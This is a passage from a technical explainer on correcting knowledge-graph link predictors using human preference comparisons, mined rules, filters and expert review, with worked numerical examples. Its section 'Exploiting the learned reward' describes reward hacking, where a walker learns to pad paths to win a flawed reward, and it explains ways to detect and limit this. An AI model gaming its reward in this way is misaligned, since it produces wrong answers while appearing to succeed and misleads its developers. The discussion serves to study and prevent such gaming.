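P(first preferred) = exp(S₁) ÷ (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

For the region and pepper paths, this is 3.32 ÷ (3.32 + 1.49) = 0.69. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69, since only the difference matters. So neither a high score nor being preferred to another path shows that a path is acceptable.

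Training then reduces a loss, which is large when the judge's reply was one that the formula thought unlikely:

loss = −μ · ln P − (1 − μ) · ln(1 − P)

Here μ is 1 if the judge prefers the first path, 0 if they prefer the second, and 0.5 if they have no preference. The last column of the table gives μ − P, the direction and strength of the push on the first path's score. The second path's score gets an equal push in the opposite direction.

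| Judge's reply | μ | Loss | Push on the region path's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region path is better | 1 | 0.371 | +0.31 |
| Pepper path is better | 0 | 1.171 | −0.69 |
| No preference | 0.5 | 0.771 | −0.19 |

An unexpected reply moves the scores more than an expected one. A reply of "no preference" pulls the two scores together, because its loss is lowest, at 0.693, when they are equal. If a judge gives this reply because both paths are bad, training makes their scores equal but not low. Christiano and colleagues also let people say that they couldn't compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the training data.

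They also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Suppose one path scores 6 points more than another and a judge picks the worse one by mistake. The loss is 6.0 without this assumption and about 2.95 with it, so a single mistake distorts the scores less. Wehner's formula has no such term, but it would be easy to add.

### Which pairs the judge sees

A walker produces far more pairs than people could compare. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each network in the ensemble predict the preference, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The table shows this method applied to two pairs early in training. The Hungary pair consists of the region path and the pepper path. In the Israel pair, one path goes through Lebanon and West Asia to Asia, and the other stops at Egypt, so its answer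 isn't a continent.

| Network | Region path | Pepper path | P(region preferred) | Path to Asia | Path to Egypt | P(Asia preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.88 |

The predictions for the Hungary pair have a variance of 0.024, and those for the Israel pair have a variance of 0, so the judge sees the Hungary pair.

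The 2017 rule is better to implement than the slightly different one Wehner describes, which picks pairs by the variance of the predicted rewards rather than the predicted preferences. That rule would pick the Israel pair here, because each path's scores spread over 2 points, compared with less than 1 point for the paths from Hungary. But all three networks already score the same path from Israel higher, and by the same margin, so training on the judge's reply would change them little.

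Even choosing pairs by disagreement has had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, tested several rules on simulated robot-arm tasks with only ten comparisons per task. On the seven tasks for which they compared rules within the same training method, the average score was 58 with random pairs, 57 with pairs chosen by disagreement and 83 with their own rule. They argue that choosing by disagreement uses up comparisons on refining the scores of behaviour that the best policy would never show. Their rule is meant to select the pairs whose comparison would reveal most about which policy is best. For a walker, that would mean asking about paths that could be the best rather than about the order of clearly bad ones.

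*LEMUR* (2026) also found that choosing uncertain pairs was only modestly better than choosing pairs at random, and that the amount of behaviour in each comparison mattered more. A LiEr comparison covers two complete paths, but they concern only one or two entities. Showing judges the rules behind the paths might let each reply cover more cases, though the judges would then have to think of the exceptions themselves.

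The ten pairs with the most disagreement may also all reflect the same doubt, for example about pepper, which one reply would have settled. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses the statistics of experimental design to choose a whole batch of comparisons together, so several people can answer them at the same time. Wehner reports no comparison for LiEr between choosing pairs by disagreement and choosing them at random, so a developer should run one before assuming that selection by disagreement saves work.

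### Updating the walker

LiEr trains the walker with REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that MINERVA also uses. After each walk, the program compares the walk's reward R with a baseline b, a moving average of recent rewards. It then changes the network's weights in proportion to

(R − b) × the gradient of ln p(walk)

where p(walk) is the probability the walker gave to the steps it took, and the gradient is the change in weights that would raise that probability fastest. Steps in walks that beat the baseline become more likely, and steps in walks that fall short of it become less likely.

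Suppose the walker has tried both paths from Hungary, with a reward of 1.2 for the region walk and 0.4 for the pepper walk, and the baseline is 0.8. The rewards are then 0.4 above and 0.4 below the baseline. If the program could adjust the four scores at Hungary directly, with a step size of 1, the two walks together would raise the region link's score from 1.0 to 1.4 and lower the pepper link's from 1.5 to 1.1. The region link's probability would rise from 0.29 to 0.44, and the pepper link's would fall from 0.48 to 0.33. A real update is much smaller and changes weights that also affect other countries. MINERVA would not have favoured the region walk, because it gives both walks the same reward.

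MINERVA takes 20 walks per query to reduce the effect of chance, and adds a small bonus for spreading probability over several links. LiEr keeps this bonus and also hides some links at random, so that the walker keeps exploring. Some recent systems replace the moving baseline with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which takes each path's reward, subtracts the average reward of the paths sampled for the same question, and divides by their standard deviation. In the example, the two walks would count as +1 and −1 instead of +0.4 and −0.4. This may suit a learned reward, whose scale can shift each time new replies arrive from the judges.

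### The whole loop

1. Prepare the graph. Add the reverse links and the stay action, and turn each training triple into a query. Hide the triple itself while the walker answers, or it can simply follow the link it is supposed to predict.
2. Start the walker and the reward networks with random weights, or pretrain the walker as described below.
3. Let the walker take several walks for each query in a batch.
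4. Pair up walks that answer the same kind of query, have every reward network predict the preference, and keep the pairs with the most disagreement.
5. Ask a judge about those pairs and add the replies to a database.
6. Train the reward networks on the whole database. Stop when the loss no longer improves on comparisons held back for checking.
7. Score the walks with the ensemble's average and update the walker by REINFORCE.
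8. Go back to step 3 until the judges' verdicts on fresh paths stop improving.

In the factory trial, whose graph had 375 entities, Wehner used 64-dimensional vectors, an LSTM of size 256, hidden layers of size 128 and a learning rate of 0.001. The judge answered ten comparisons in each of the first 12 rounds and none in the remaining 38.

### The assumed order and the missing case

Wehner assumes that right answers reached by valid reasoning rank first, followed by right answers reached by invalid reasoning, then wrong answers reached by invalid reasoning. In an example of the last kind, the path goes from Hungary to neighbouring Austria and stops, so the model wrongly places Hungary in Austria.

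The order does not include wrong answers reached by an approved pattern, such as the path from Israel through Egypt to Africa. If a judge has to compare that path with a pepper path from Israel to Asia, either choice teaches the reward model something false. If the judge prefers the pepper path because its answer is right, training raises the reward for a pepper step and lowers it for a neighbour step. The networks share their weights across all countries, so some of this change will carry over to Hungary. If the judge prefers the path through Egypt because its pattern is sensible, the walker gets a higher reward for answering "Africa".

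The conflict arises because one number has to express both the quality of the steps and the correctness of the answer. During training, a judge doesn't need to assess the answer, because the hidden triple already contains it. *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph. When the system's path generator is refined, a path gets a reward of 0 unless it reaches a correct answer. If it does, the reward is its learned score, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Under this formula, the region path's score of 1.2 becomes a reward of 0.77, the pepper path's 0.4 becomes 0.60, and the path through Egypt gets 0 no matter how sensible its pattern is.

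Gao and colleagues' learned score comes from answers alone, without judges. They score sequences of relations and penalise each one by the share of wrong entities it leads to. If Israel's only neighbours in the graph were Lebanon and Egypt, the sequence "neighbour, then continent" would lead to Asia and Africa, so half of its results would be wrong and it would get half the full penalty. This is fair to a rule with exceptions, but the pepper link in Wehner's altered dataset gets no penalty because it leads only to right answers during training. Judges could supply the scores while the known answers decide whether a path gets any credit, but neither Wehner nor Gao and colleagues tested this combination.

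Adding the two rewards is riskier than multiplying them. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the learned human reward, times a weight, to the ordinary task reward. For example, if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the path through Egypt, which gives a wrong answer but has a human score of 1.0, earns 0.5 with a weight of 0.5. A pepper path that gives a right answer and has a human score of 0.4 earns 1.2. With a weight of 2, the path to the wrong answer earns more, 2.0 compared with 1.8.

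*Explore-on-Graph* (2026) rewards a language model for the right answer and for the share of a known correct path that appears in its reasoning, without using any judgements. This works where someone has already established the correct path, but it gives little credit for a sound alternative, such as reaching Central Europe through Slovenia.

### Early lock-in

Judges compare pairs of paths taken from the walker's walks. The early walks are nearly random, and many pairs contain two useless paths. If the judges' early replies are ambiguous, the reward model may give high scores to the wrong kind of path. The walker then takes more of those paths, and the next pairs contain little else. Wehner found that LiEr seldom recovers once this happens.

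*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same problem on a small grid. A simulated robot should visit every tomato plant, but a faulty reward function also rewards it for visiting a sprinkler, so it goes there and stays. When the paper's method corrects the reward function using samples of this behaviour, nearly all the samples come from around the sprinkler, and the corrected function still doesn't send the robot to the tomatoes in the other half of the grid.

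Wehner's first remedy is a warm-up phase. The program tracks how uncertain the reward ensemble is, and if the uncertainty hasn't fallen clearly by the end of the phase, training starts again with new random weights. Wehner found this made results less variable. But low uncertainty means only that the networks agree. If the first replies happened to favour pepper, the networks would agree on pepper and training wouldn't restart. The developer should keep the database when a run restarts, because the replies are about paths and remain usable with a new walker.

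The other main remedy is pretraining, in which the walker learns first from MINERVA's reward for right answers and then from the judges' preferences. On the graphs of real-world facts, this gave Wehner better results than starting from preferences, because the walker had already learned to navigate the graph. Pretraining could backfire where shortcuts are common, since the reward for right answers teaches a walker to use the pepper link. Wehner reports that right answers in the real-world graphs mostly required valid reasoning, so the improvement there doesn't show that pretraining is safe in a graph full of shortcuts.

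As a different precaution in their video-game experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward networks for 200 rounds on comparisons of an untrained player's behaviour before the player began to learn. They also asked for more comparisons early in training than later. Another option is to show judges some paths that the walker did not choose. Gao and colleagues collect candidate paths by searching outwards from the entity in the question, so the candidates don't depend on which paths a walker tends to choose.

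### Choosing between two bad paths

Early comparisons can help even when both paths are wrong. On the hardest task with countries and continents, Wehner noticed that judging went better when the user consistently preferred paths that visited a region. These paths often ended at the region, which was wrong, but the walker began to visit regions more often, and from there it had a good chance of finding the link to the continent.

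The judge who makes this choice is rewarding the path for what it could become. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people often judge this way, preferring a piece of behaviour because they expect a good continuation, and that explaining preferences by summed rewards misses this. LiEr's formula sums rewards, so it credits the steps of the unfinished path as they stand, including the decision to stop at the region.

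*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows how such credit can slow training later. The model can stall near a bad output with a middling score on the way to a better one, even if the bad output never becomes its most likely output. Once the walker regularly reaches continents, the judges should therefore compare paths that stop at the region with paths that go on, so that the reward model learns to score the finished path higher.

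### Exploiting the learned reward

A reward model only approximates what judges want, and training pushes the walker towards whatever scores highest, even if the reward model scored it highly by mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking. In the earlier example, the region path to Europe earned 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for its three steps, a total of 1.2. Now suppose that judges preferred paths with regions in them, and the reward networks learned from this to also give 0.5 for each step spent waiting at a region. A walker that goes to Central Europe and waits there twice then earns 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.8. Because this is more than 1.2, the walker will learn to answer that Hungary's continent is Central Europe.

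In the example, the learned reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8 as the answers get worse. The developer can see the problem only in a measure the walker isn't trained on, such as the share of right answers on queries held back from training, or judges' verdicts on a fresh sample of paths. Other warning signs are a sudden loss of variety in the walks and high-scoring paths that look strange to a person. The paths the walker takes most often are also worth checking if the reward networks score them differently, but networks trained on the same replies can share a mistake.

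Christiano and colleagues saw this happen when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the program learns. LiEr's loop allows for this, but in the factory trial the judge stopped after 12 of 50 rounds, which left the walker 38 rounds to find errors that nobody would correct. Either good training or exploitation could explain a rising average reward in those later rounds.

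In experiments with language models, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that exploitation of the reward model was more pronounced when the model had learned from noisy labels or from less data. A reward model for reasoning paths is likely to have both noisy labels and limited data.

Several recent methods limit the damage without removing its cause. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens updates where the reward is likely to be wrong. LiEr already has the ensemble this requires, but rewards walks using only the ensemble's average. Yang and colleagues give less weight to future rewards where estimates of those rewards vary most. This probably matters less in walks of three to five steps than in long robot movements. Another option is to penalise the walker for moving far from an earlier, trusted version of itself.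 As *Controllable AI* (2026) notes, this limits how far a model drifts but does not repair a faulty reward. If the trusted version is a walker pretrained on right answers, the penalty would also keep it close to the pepper path.

### Blaming the right step

One comparison shows that a path is worse but not which of its steps is wrong. Suppose a path goes from Hungary to neighbouring Slovenia and then to Europe by Slovenia's pepper link. If a judge prefers the region path, LiEr's loss lowers the sum of the pepper path's step rewards, which can lower the reward for the harmless step to Slovenia. Many comparisons will usually correct this, but judges' time is scarce.

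*SCPRM* (2026), a reward model for questions about knowledge graphs, also trains on pairs of good and bad paths, but it widens the gap in reward at the first wrong step of the bad path. A judge could mark that step with one extra click. In the example, the judge would click the pepper link, and the step to Slovenia would keep its reward.

A separate reward model may not be necessary. *PathMind* (2025) trains a language model directly on preferred and less preferred paths, so there are fewer networks to train and no reward model that can become outdated. But a reward model can score new paths that nobody has compared, and a developer can check its highest-scoring paths for mistakes before training the walker on them.

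## Correcting a link predictor with rules, filters and direct steering

A learned reward is useful when people can recognise a bad path but can't say in general what is wrong with it. In the pepper case, they can say that where a country buys its pepper has no bearing on its continent, and a developer can act on that without a reward model. Before training, the developer can change the graph. During training, the reward can favour paths that follow approved rules. After prediction, a program or an expert can sort good explanations from bad ones. During use, the person asking the question can redirect the search. Changes before or during training affect every later answer, but filtering explanations or redirecting a search does not change the model.

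### One ban against many comparisons

The crudest way to ban the consumesPepperFrom relation is to delete every triple that uses it and retrain the model. This works for any link predictor, including embedding models, which have no path to block. With a walker, the developer can instead keep the graph intact and block the link while the walker runs.

The walker at Hungary gave a probability of 0.29 to Central Europe, 0.13 to Slovenia, 0.48 to the pepper link and 0.10 to staying. If the program removes the pepper link, the other probabilities rise proportionally, to 0.56 for Central Europe, 0.25 for Slovenia and 0.19 for staying. The same line of code does this for every country without retraining.

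Comparisons take longer. In the idealised update described earlier, one walk along each path only lowered the pepper link to 0.33. Bringing it below 0.01 takes seven such updates, and the link never reaches zero. Before these updates, the reward model has to learn from judges that pepper steps deserve a low score. A judge who answered 120 comparisons, as in Wehner's factory trial, would need 40 minutes at 20 seconds each.

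So the ban is the better choice when the fault is one known relation that is irrelevant to the query. MINERVA's MRR on the countries data was about twice as high without the pepper relation, but Wehner had changed another relation too, so this is only a rough guide to the benefit.

Suppose the same graph also has to answer (Hungary, tradesWith, ?). A country that sells Hungary its pepper trades with Hungary, so the relation that led the walker to wrong answers about continents is strong evidence here, and deleting it would make the model worse. A walker has access to the query at every step, so the developer can forbid pepper links for inContinent queries and allow them for tradesWith queries. Embedding models can't restrict a relation to certain queries this way because all queries share one set of vectors, so the developer would have to train a separate copy for questions about continents.

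Banning a relation does more damage when the relation is also useful for the query in which it sometimes misleads the walker. After seeing the path from Israel through Egypt to Africa, an expert might want to forbid neighborOf, but the walker could not answer the middle task of the countries benchmark without it. The expert can express a more moderate opinion by comparing paths, for example by saying that a path through a neighbour is better than one through pepper and worse than one through a region.

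A ban also blocks only the shortcut that somebody has noticed. If every country also buys its salt from its own continent, the walker gets the same reward for the salt path as it did for the pepper path, and may switch to it. Judges who are still comparing paths might notice this if the salt path appears in their pairs.

It makes sense for the developer to first list the path patterns that the walker uses most and have an expert review the top of the list. The developer can then block the patterns that are irrelevant to that type of query, retrain the walker, and list the patterns again. After that, the developer can reserve comparisons for paths that differ only in how good they are.

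### Designing the input

People can also add knowledge before training without banning anything. In *Harmonizing Human Insights and AI Precision*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote a procedure that summarises each entity's surroundings as a list of numbers, one for each relation. Outgoing links count as positive, incoming links count as negative, and distant links count for less. Training TransE with these lists raised its MRR from 0.289 to 0.329 on FB15k-237 and from 0.176 to 0.202 on WN18RR.

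Here, people contribute an idea about what makes two entities similar. Nobody judged any facts or paths, and the pepper relation would get its own number like any other relation. Better accuracy from such features is therefore not evidence that the model reasons better.

In *Heterogeneous Relational Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs with Reinforcement Learning*, Saebi, Krieg and colleagues (2020) narrow the walker's choices by entity type. In their example, the question is which sport Reggie Miller plays, and the walker has reached Michael Jordan, one of Miller's competitors. Jordan is linked to basketball, but also to a birthplace, a wife and an award. The program scores the possible next entities using vectors that include their types and keeps only the best matches, which should favour a sport over a person or a place.

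Their program learns these preferences from the graph, but a developer could write type restrictions by hand. These restrictions would remove many absurd paths, though not the pepper path, because its answer is a continent, which is the right type.

### RuleGuider and the confidence of mined rules

Rewarding approved rules is gentler than a ban, because the walker can still take other routes. Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Collaborative Agents with Rule Guidance for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, do this with rules that AnyBURL has mined from the graph. In their system, RuleGuider, one network chooses the next relation and another chooses the next entity. Training has four stages:

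1. Train an embedding model on the graph.
2. Mine rules with AnyBURL and keep those with a confidence of at least 0.15.
3. Train the relation network alone, rewarding it only for following confident rules.
4. Train both networks together on a mixture of two rewards.

The mixture is

R = λ × R_rule + (1 − λ) × R_hit

R_rule is the confidence of the rule that the path follows. R_hit is the reward that Lin and colleagues used, which gives 1 for a known correct answer and partial credit for a plausible one. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

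Suppose that λ is 0.5, the region rule has a confidence of 0.9 because some continents are missing from the graph, and the pepper rule has a confidence of 1. Ignoring a small smoothing term, the region path receives a reward of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95, and the pepper path receives 1. MINERVA's reward was the same for both paths, but adding the mined rules makes the pepper path's reward higher. If an expert removes the pepper rule first, the pepper path receives only 0.5. Mined rules can therefore guide a walker away from rare coincidences in the data, but they reinforce a shortcut that succeeds consistently.

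Lei and colleagues compared RuleGuider with the walker of Lin and colleagues, using the ComplEx embedding model in both. RuleGuider had a higher MRR on WN18RR (0.480 versus 0.461) and on NELL-995, another benchmark graph (0.736 versus 0.712). On FB15k-237, its MRR was only slightly higher (0.395 versus 0.393), and it ranked the correct answer first less often (31.3% versus 32.9%). They suggest that this graph has too many relations and too few good rules.

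The walker also followed the rules less often once right answers counted again in training. On WN18RR, the share of its top predictions that followed a mined rule fell from 69.2% after the third stage to 40.7% after the fourth. On NELL-995, it fell from 44.9% to 24.5%. A developer who wants the walker to keep to expert rules can't assume that the effect of early training on them will last.

Lei and colleagues also had three Mechanical Turk workers compare paths for each of 300 facts sampled from FB15k-237. The workers chose the path that better explained the fact, or a third option if the paths tied or were both unreasonable. RuleGuider's path won 63% of the majority votes and the rival's won 37%, excluding facts on which all three workers disagreed.

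The vote is better evidence about reasoning than the MRR, because both paths led to the same correct answer. But the third option never received more than one vote for any fact, which is odd because Lv and colleagues had found most paths from a walker of the same type as the rival unreasonable. The workers may have felt obliged to pick a winner. The vote supports the claim that RuleGuider's paths were better, but it is weak evidence of how many were good.

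### PoLo and ten patterns for finding new uses of drugs

Rules suit drug research because pharmacologists already know some of the mechanisms by which drugs work. Researchers can treat drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, as link prediction by asking a model to fill in (drug, treats, ?). In *Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning With Logical Rules on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2021) built a walker for this task called PoLo and tested it on Hetionet, a graph that combines 29 biomedical databases and has 47,031 entities and about 2.25 million triples. Only 755 of the triples link a drug to a disease it treats.

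One path in Hetionet goes from the cancer drug sorafenib to a gene it binds, AURKC, then to pazopanib, which binds the same gene, and finally to kidney cancer, which pazopanib treats. With the names replaced by types, this becomes a pattern: a drug may treat a disease if it binds the same gene as another drug that treats it. PoLo adds a bonus for such patterns to MINERVA's reward:

R = (1 if the disease is right, otherwise 0) + b × λ × s

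Here s is the score of the pattern that the path matches, or 0 if it matches none, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The developer can set b to 1 for every walk, or to 1 for walks that end at a right answer and 0 for the rest. With λ at 0, PoLo becomes MINERVA. The table gives the rewards for λ = 3.

| Path | Right disease? | Reward if b is always 1 | Reward if b is 1 only for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
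| Through a drug of the same class (s = 0.446) | Yes | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Through a drug of the same class (s = 0.446) | No | 1.34 | 0 |
| Through a drug that binds the same gene (s = 0.143) | Yes | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| By a pattern that is not on the list | Yes | 1 | 1 |

If b is always 1, a wrong answer reached through the best pattern gets a higher reward than a right answer reached through an unlisted one. Liu and colleagues tried both settings of b, and values of λ from 1 to 5, when searching for the best configuration. Anyone using expert rules should probably restrict the bonus to right answers, since even a good pattern often leads to the wrong disease.

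PoLo's list came from other researchers' earlier tests of 1,206 patterns in Hetionet, not from experts writing rules. Those tests found 27 patterns that helped a statistical model predict treatments. Liu and colleagues took the ten that had at most three links and counted in favour of a treatment. They scored each one by sampling 5,000 matching paths and counting how often the drug treated the disease. They point out that the formula would work just as well with patterns from a pharmacologist, but their results don't show how well rules written by people would perform.

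Over five training runs, the average MRR was 0.370 for MINERVA and 0.402 for PoLo. When PoLo also discarded every path that matched none of the ten patterns before ranking the answers, its average rose to 0.430, so the filter added almost as much as the reward had.

The reward changed the walker's behavior only slightly. PoLo followed a listed pattern in 41.7% of its test walks, compared with 36.9% for MINERVA. About nine-tenths of those PoLo walks used a single pattern, in which the drug shares a side effect with another drug that treats the disease. This pattern's score was only 0.058, one of the lowest on the list, and it led to a right answer 16.9% of the time. Two drugs that both cause nausea may have little else in common, so a pharmacologist should review this pattern first. A single judgment of this pattern would cover more than a third of all PoLo's walks, far more than a comparison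 between two paths could.

### Rewarding specific explanations

A reward can also be based on a general view of what makes an explanation good. REx, the system Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025) present in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, rewards paths through specific entities. Their example of a poor explanation is that sunitinib treats renal cancer because it is an antineoplastic agent, such agents treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer. Every step is correct, but the explanation is too general to teach a scientist anything.

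REx multiplies two numbers, so a path to the wrong answer earns nothing, as in Gao and colleagues' system. Fidelity is 1 if the path reaches the right disease and 0 if it doesn't. Relevance is the average information content of the path, which is high for entities with few links:

IC(entity) = −log(number of links the entity has ÷ number of triples in the graph)

A link's value is the average of the values of the two entities it connects, and a path's value is the average of its links' values. "Cancer" has many links, so paths through it score low, while a path through a particular gene scores higher.

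This measure accounts for how rare the entities are but ignores what the relations mean, as the five-triple graph about Hungary shows. Hungary and Central Europe have three links each and Europe has two, so with natural logarithms their information content is 0.51, 0.51 and 0.92. The region path then has a relevance of 0.61 and the pepper path 0.71. Both reach Europe, so the pepper path earns the higher reward. Five triples are far too few for a fair test, but the problem doesn't depend on the graph's size.

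Scientists have studied some genes much more than others, which gives those genes more links. To make the measure less sensitive to this imbalance, Nunes and colleagues designed REx to first group similar entities and count the links between groups. REx also keeps the most specific path for each pattern and merges these paths into one diagram, so the reader sees several kinds of explanation. Nunes and colleagues report more accurate predictions than earlier methods on three biomedical graphs. A developer could combine their reward with an expert's list of irrelevant relations to add the knowledge missing from the formula.

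### Filtering evidence at a drug company

After a model is trained, people can still decide which of its explanations deserve attention. *An experimentally validated approach to automated biological evidence generation in drug discovery* (Sudhahar, Ozer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the British company Healx does this. AnyBURL predicts drugs for a disease and supplies the rules behind each prediction. A program then finds all the paths that fit the rules, and there can be far too many paths for anyone to read.

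The company's scientists had noticed that AnyBURL's most confident rules were often the least useful. A typical one says that a drug treats a disease if it treats a broader category of that disease. Rules that pass through genes and biological pathways had lower confidence but told the scientists more about how a drug might work. So the system ignores confidence and applies four steps:

1. **Discard uninformative rules.** A rule goes if it has more than one link between a disease and a broader or narrower category, or more than two links that only record a trial or a similar preliminary status.
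2. **Prefer stronger facts.** If a drug both treats a disease and is in a trial for it, the program keeps only the path with the "treats" link.
3. **Combine the strong links.** If the strong links are spread over several paths through the same entities, the program builds the path that uses all of them.
4. **Require known biology.** The path must contain at least one gene or pathway that specialists have linked to the disease. Candidate genes have to appear in at least four of five sources before a curator checks them.

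The first step is a useful alternative to a ban, because links to broader categories can be useful in an explanation. The filter allows one such link but removes paths such as the one connecting the antibiotic tobramycin to cystic fibrosis through cataracts and the category "rare genetic disease". A developer could treat neighborOf similarly, allowing one step to a neighbour but forbidding chains of them, though the model would then miss some answers in the hardest countries task.

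Sudhahar and colleagues tested the filter on approved drugs for two diseases, after removing the direct links between the drugs and diseases. The table shows how many paths remained.

| Disease | Approved drugs | All short paths | Paths from AnyBURL's rules | Paths after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 45 | 719,203 | 156,254 | 34,738 |
| Cystic fibrosis | 17 | 310,901 | 112,276 | 44,025 |

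The filter removed 78% of AnyBURL's paths for Parkinson's disease and 61% for cystic fibrosis. Hundreds or thousands of paths per drug still remained, which Sudhahar and colleagues agree is too many to review. Fragile X syndrome, a rare genetic disorder with no approved treatment in the graph, had a manageable number of paths, with 249 for the drug sulindac and 324 for ibudilast.

The filter also kept every rule that the company's scientists had marked as potentially relevant, which shows that it discards little of value. Sudhahar and colleagues couldn't measure what share of the surviving paths is good, because they had no set of correct paths to compare them with. They relied instead on experts' opinions of examples.

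Both drugs had improved behaviour and cognition in mice with a version of fragile X syndrome, so the researchers also looked for support by measuring gene activity in the treated mice. They list nine genes from the paths whose activity changed, one just short of statistical significance, and describe the agreement as strong.

The agreement is hard to assess without knowing how many genes from the paths did not change. Ibudilast blocks the enzyme made by the gene PDE4D, yet the gene became more active. Sudhahar and colleagues suggest that the cells were compensating for the blocked enzyme. That may be right, but a fall in activity would also have counted as support. The experiment makes some of the paths more credible, but it does not test whether the paths the filter keeps are better than those it discards.

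Because the filter requires known biology, it removes paths through genes that nobody has yet linked to the disease. This is a drawback when the aim is discovery, which is why the filter can be switched off. It also acts only on AnyBURL's output and leaves the rules' confidence unchanged, so the next search produces the same irrelevant paths and the filter must remove them again.

### Twelve experts review TxGNN

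Experts, rather than a program, can review predictions one at a time. In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) studied this with TxGNN, a graph neural network that ranks drugs for 17,080 diseases. Since TxGNN doesn't walk through the graph, a separate method rates the importance of each link from 0 to 1 and displays paths made of the important links.

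These explanations passed a test of faithfulness. With only the links rated above 0.5, about 15% of the total, the model's accuracy fell from 0.890 to 0.886. With only the other 85%, it fell to 0.628.

Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists then reviewed 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct, and said whether they agreed with each one and how confident they were.

| | Without explanation | With paths |
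|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54% | 79% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds |

Somebody who agreed with every prediction would have been right 12 times out of 16, or 75% of the time, which makes the apparently large improvement hard to interpret. Without explanations, the experts did worse than that because they doubted many correct predictions. The paths may have helped them tell right from wrong, or may only have led them to agree more often. Separating these possibilities would require their accuracy on the four wrong predictions alone, but the overall figure combines correct and wrong predictions. Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot and recommend a larger one with a wider range of experts and uses.

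Taking three times as long is a problem if experts have hundreds of predictions to check, though it may mean that they were reading the paths carefully.

One of TxGNN's predictions shows why a quick veto can be a mistake. For Kleefstra syndrome, a rare disorder that impairs brain development, the model ranked the sleeping pill zolpidem first. The prediction was worth a second look, even though a sedative seems a poor choice for an underactive brain. The path behind it ran through a gene connected with autism, and Huang and colleagues found anecdotal reports and some clinical studies in which zolpidem temporarily activated underactive neurons. This is thin evidence for a treatment, but a permanent rule based on the first reaction would have blocked the prediction before anyone checked it.

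### Steering a single search

The methods so far put a developer or an expert between the model and its users. Users can also intervene themselves, while the search is still going on. Fu, Xian and colleagues (2021), in *HOOPS*, propose this for shopping recommendations. Their graph connects customers, products and attributes such as brands and categories. The search begins at the customer's node and proceeds in rounds:

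1. The program finds a path to an attribute and asks whether the customer wants it.
2. If the answer is helpful, the program extends its path to that attribute. Otherwise it can stay where it is and try another.
3. It updates its list of recommended products and asks the next question, moving from broad attributes to specific ones.

Each answer rules out part of the graph, but the customers in the data are simulated. Fu and colleagues took products that people had bought on Amazon, used templates to turn the products' attributes into questions, and drew the replies partly at random, including some "I'm not sure" replies. Real people took part only in a check on question order, in which 20 raters arranged the questions from 40 conversations. The data are useful for training and comparing programs, but they can't show how well real customers steer them.

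Steering also suits shopping better than geography, because customers know best which phone case they want, but users can be wrong about which continent Israel is in. A user who believes it is in Africa could steer the walker through Egypt and get a path that seems to confirm the belief.

*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) describes a system that gives the user control over the whole route at once. A large language model translates a question into a formal database query that specifies which links to follow. The database runs the query, and the language model explains the query in plain words. If the user objects, the model edits the existing query instead of starting again.

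In their example, a user asks who wrote "graphclust" and gets no result. The explanation shows that the query looked for a publication of that name. The user replies that graphclust is a software package, the model changes only that part of the query, and the database returns the author, Tabea Rebafka.

The language model had also checked its first query for plausibility and judged it sensible, since publications do have authors. Only the user knew that the query was about the wrong thing, and a plain-language explanation made the correction possible. Pusch and colleagues therefore tested how well language models explain queries and notice errors. They wrote 90 test queries about films, many with deliberate faults, such as an actor who "eats" a film.

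This system retrieves facts and does not predict missing ones, but the same kind of amendment could guide a prediction. If a query for Hungary's continent went through the country's pepper supplier, a user could ask for it to go through the region instead. The amended query would effectively be a rule, and its route would be completely visible, whereas the reasons for a walker's choices are not fully visible.

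In both systems, a correction changes only one search, so the next user starts from the same model. A developer can reuse corrections by storing each one with the type of query it applied to. If many users independently steer questions about continents away from pepper, the developer has good reason to block that relation in those questions. An expert should check a single user's correction before the developer applies it more widely, because the user may have been steering towards a wrong answer.

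## Testing whether the reasoning has improved

Accuracy on unchanged data can't show whether a corrected model reasons better, so the developer also needs to score its paths. People can label the paths, or a program can compare them with paths or patterns that someone approved beforehand. Wehner used a program to score LiEr's paths against a list of approved patterns. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but LiEr had learned from the same list.

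### From 16 million paths to 15,458 labelled rules

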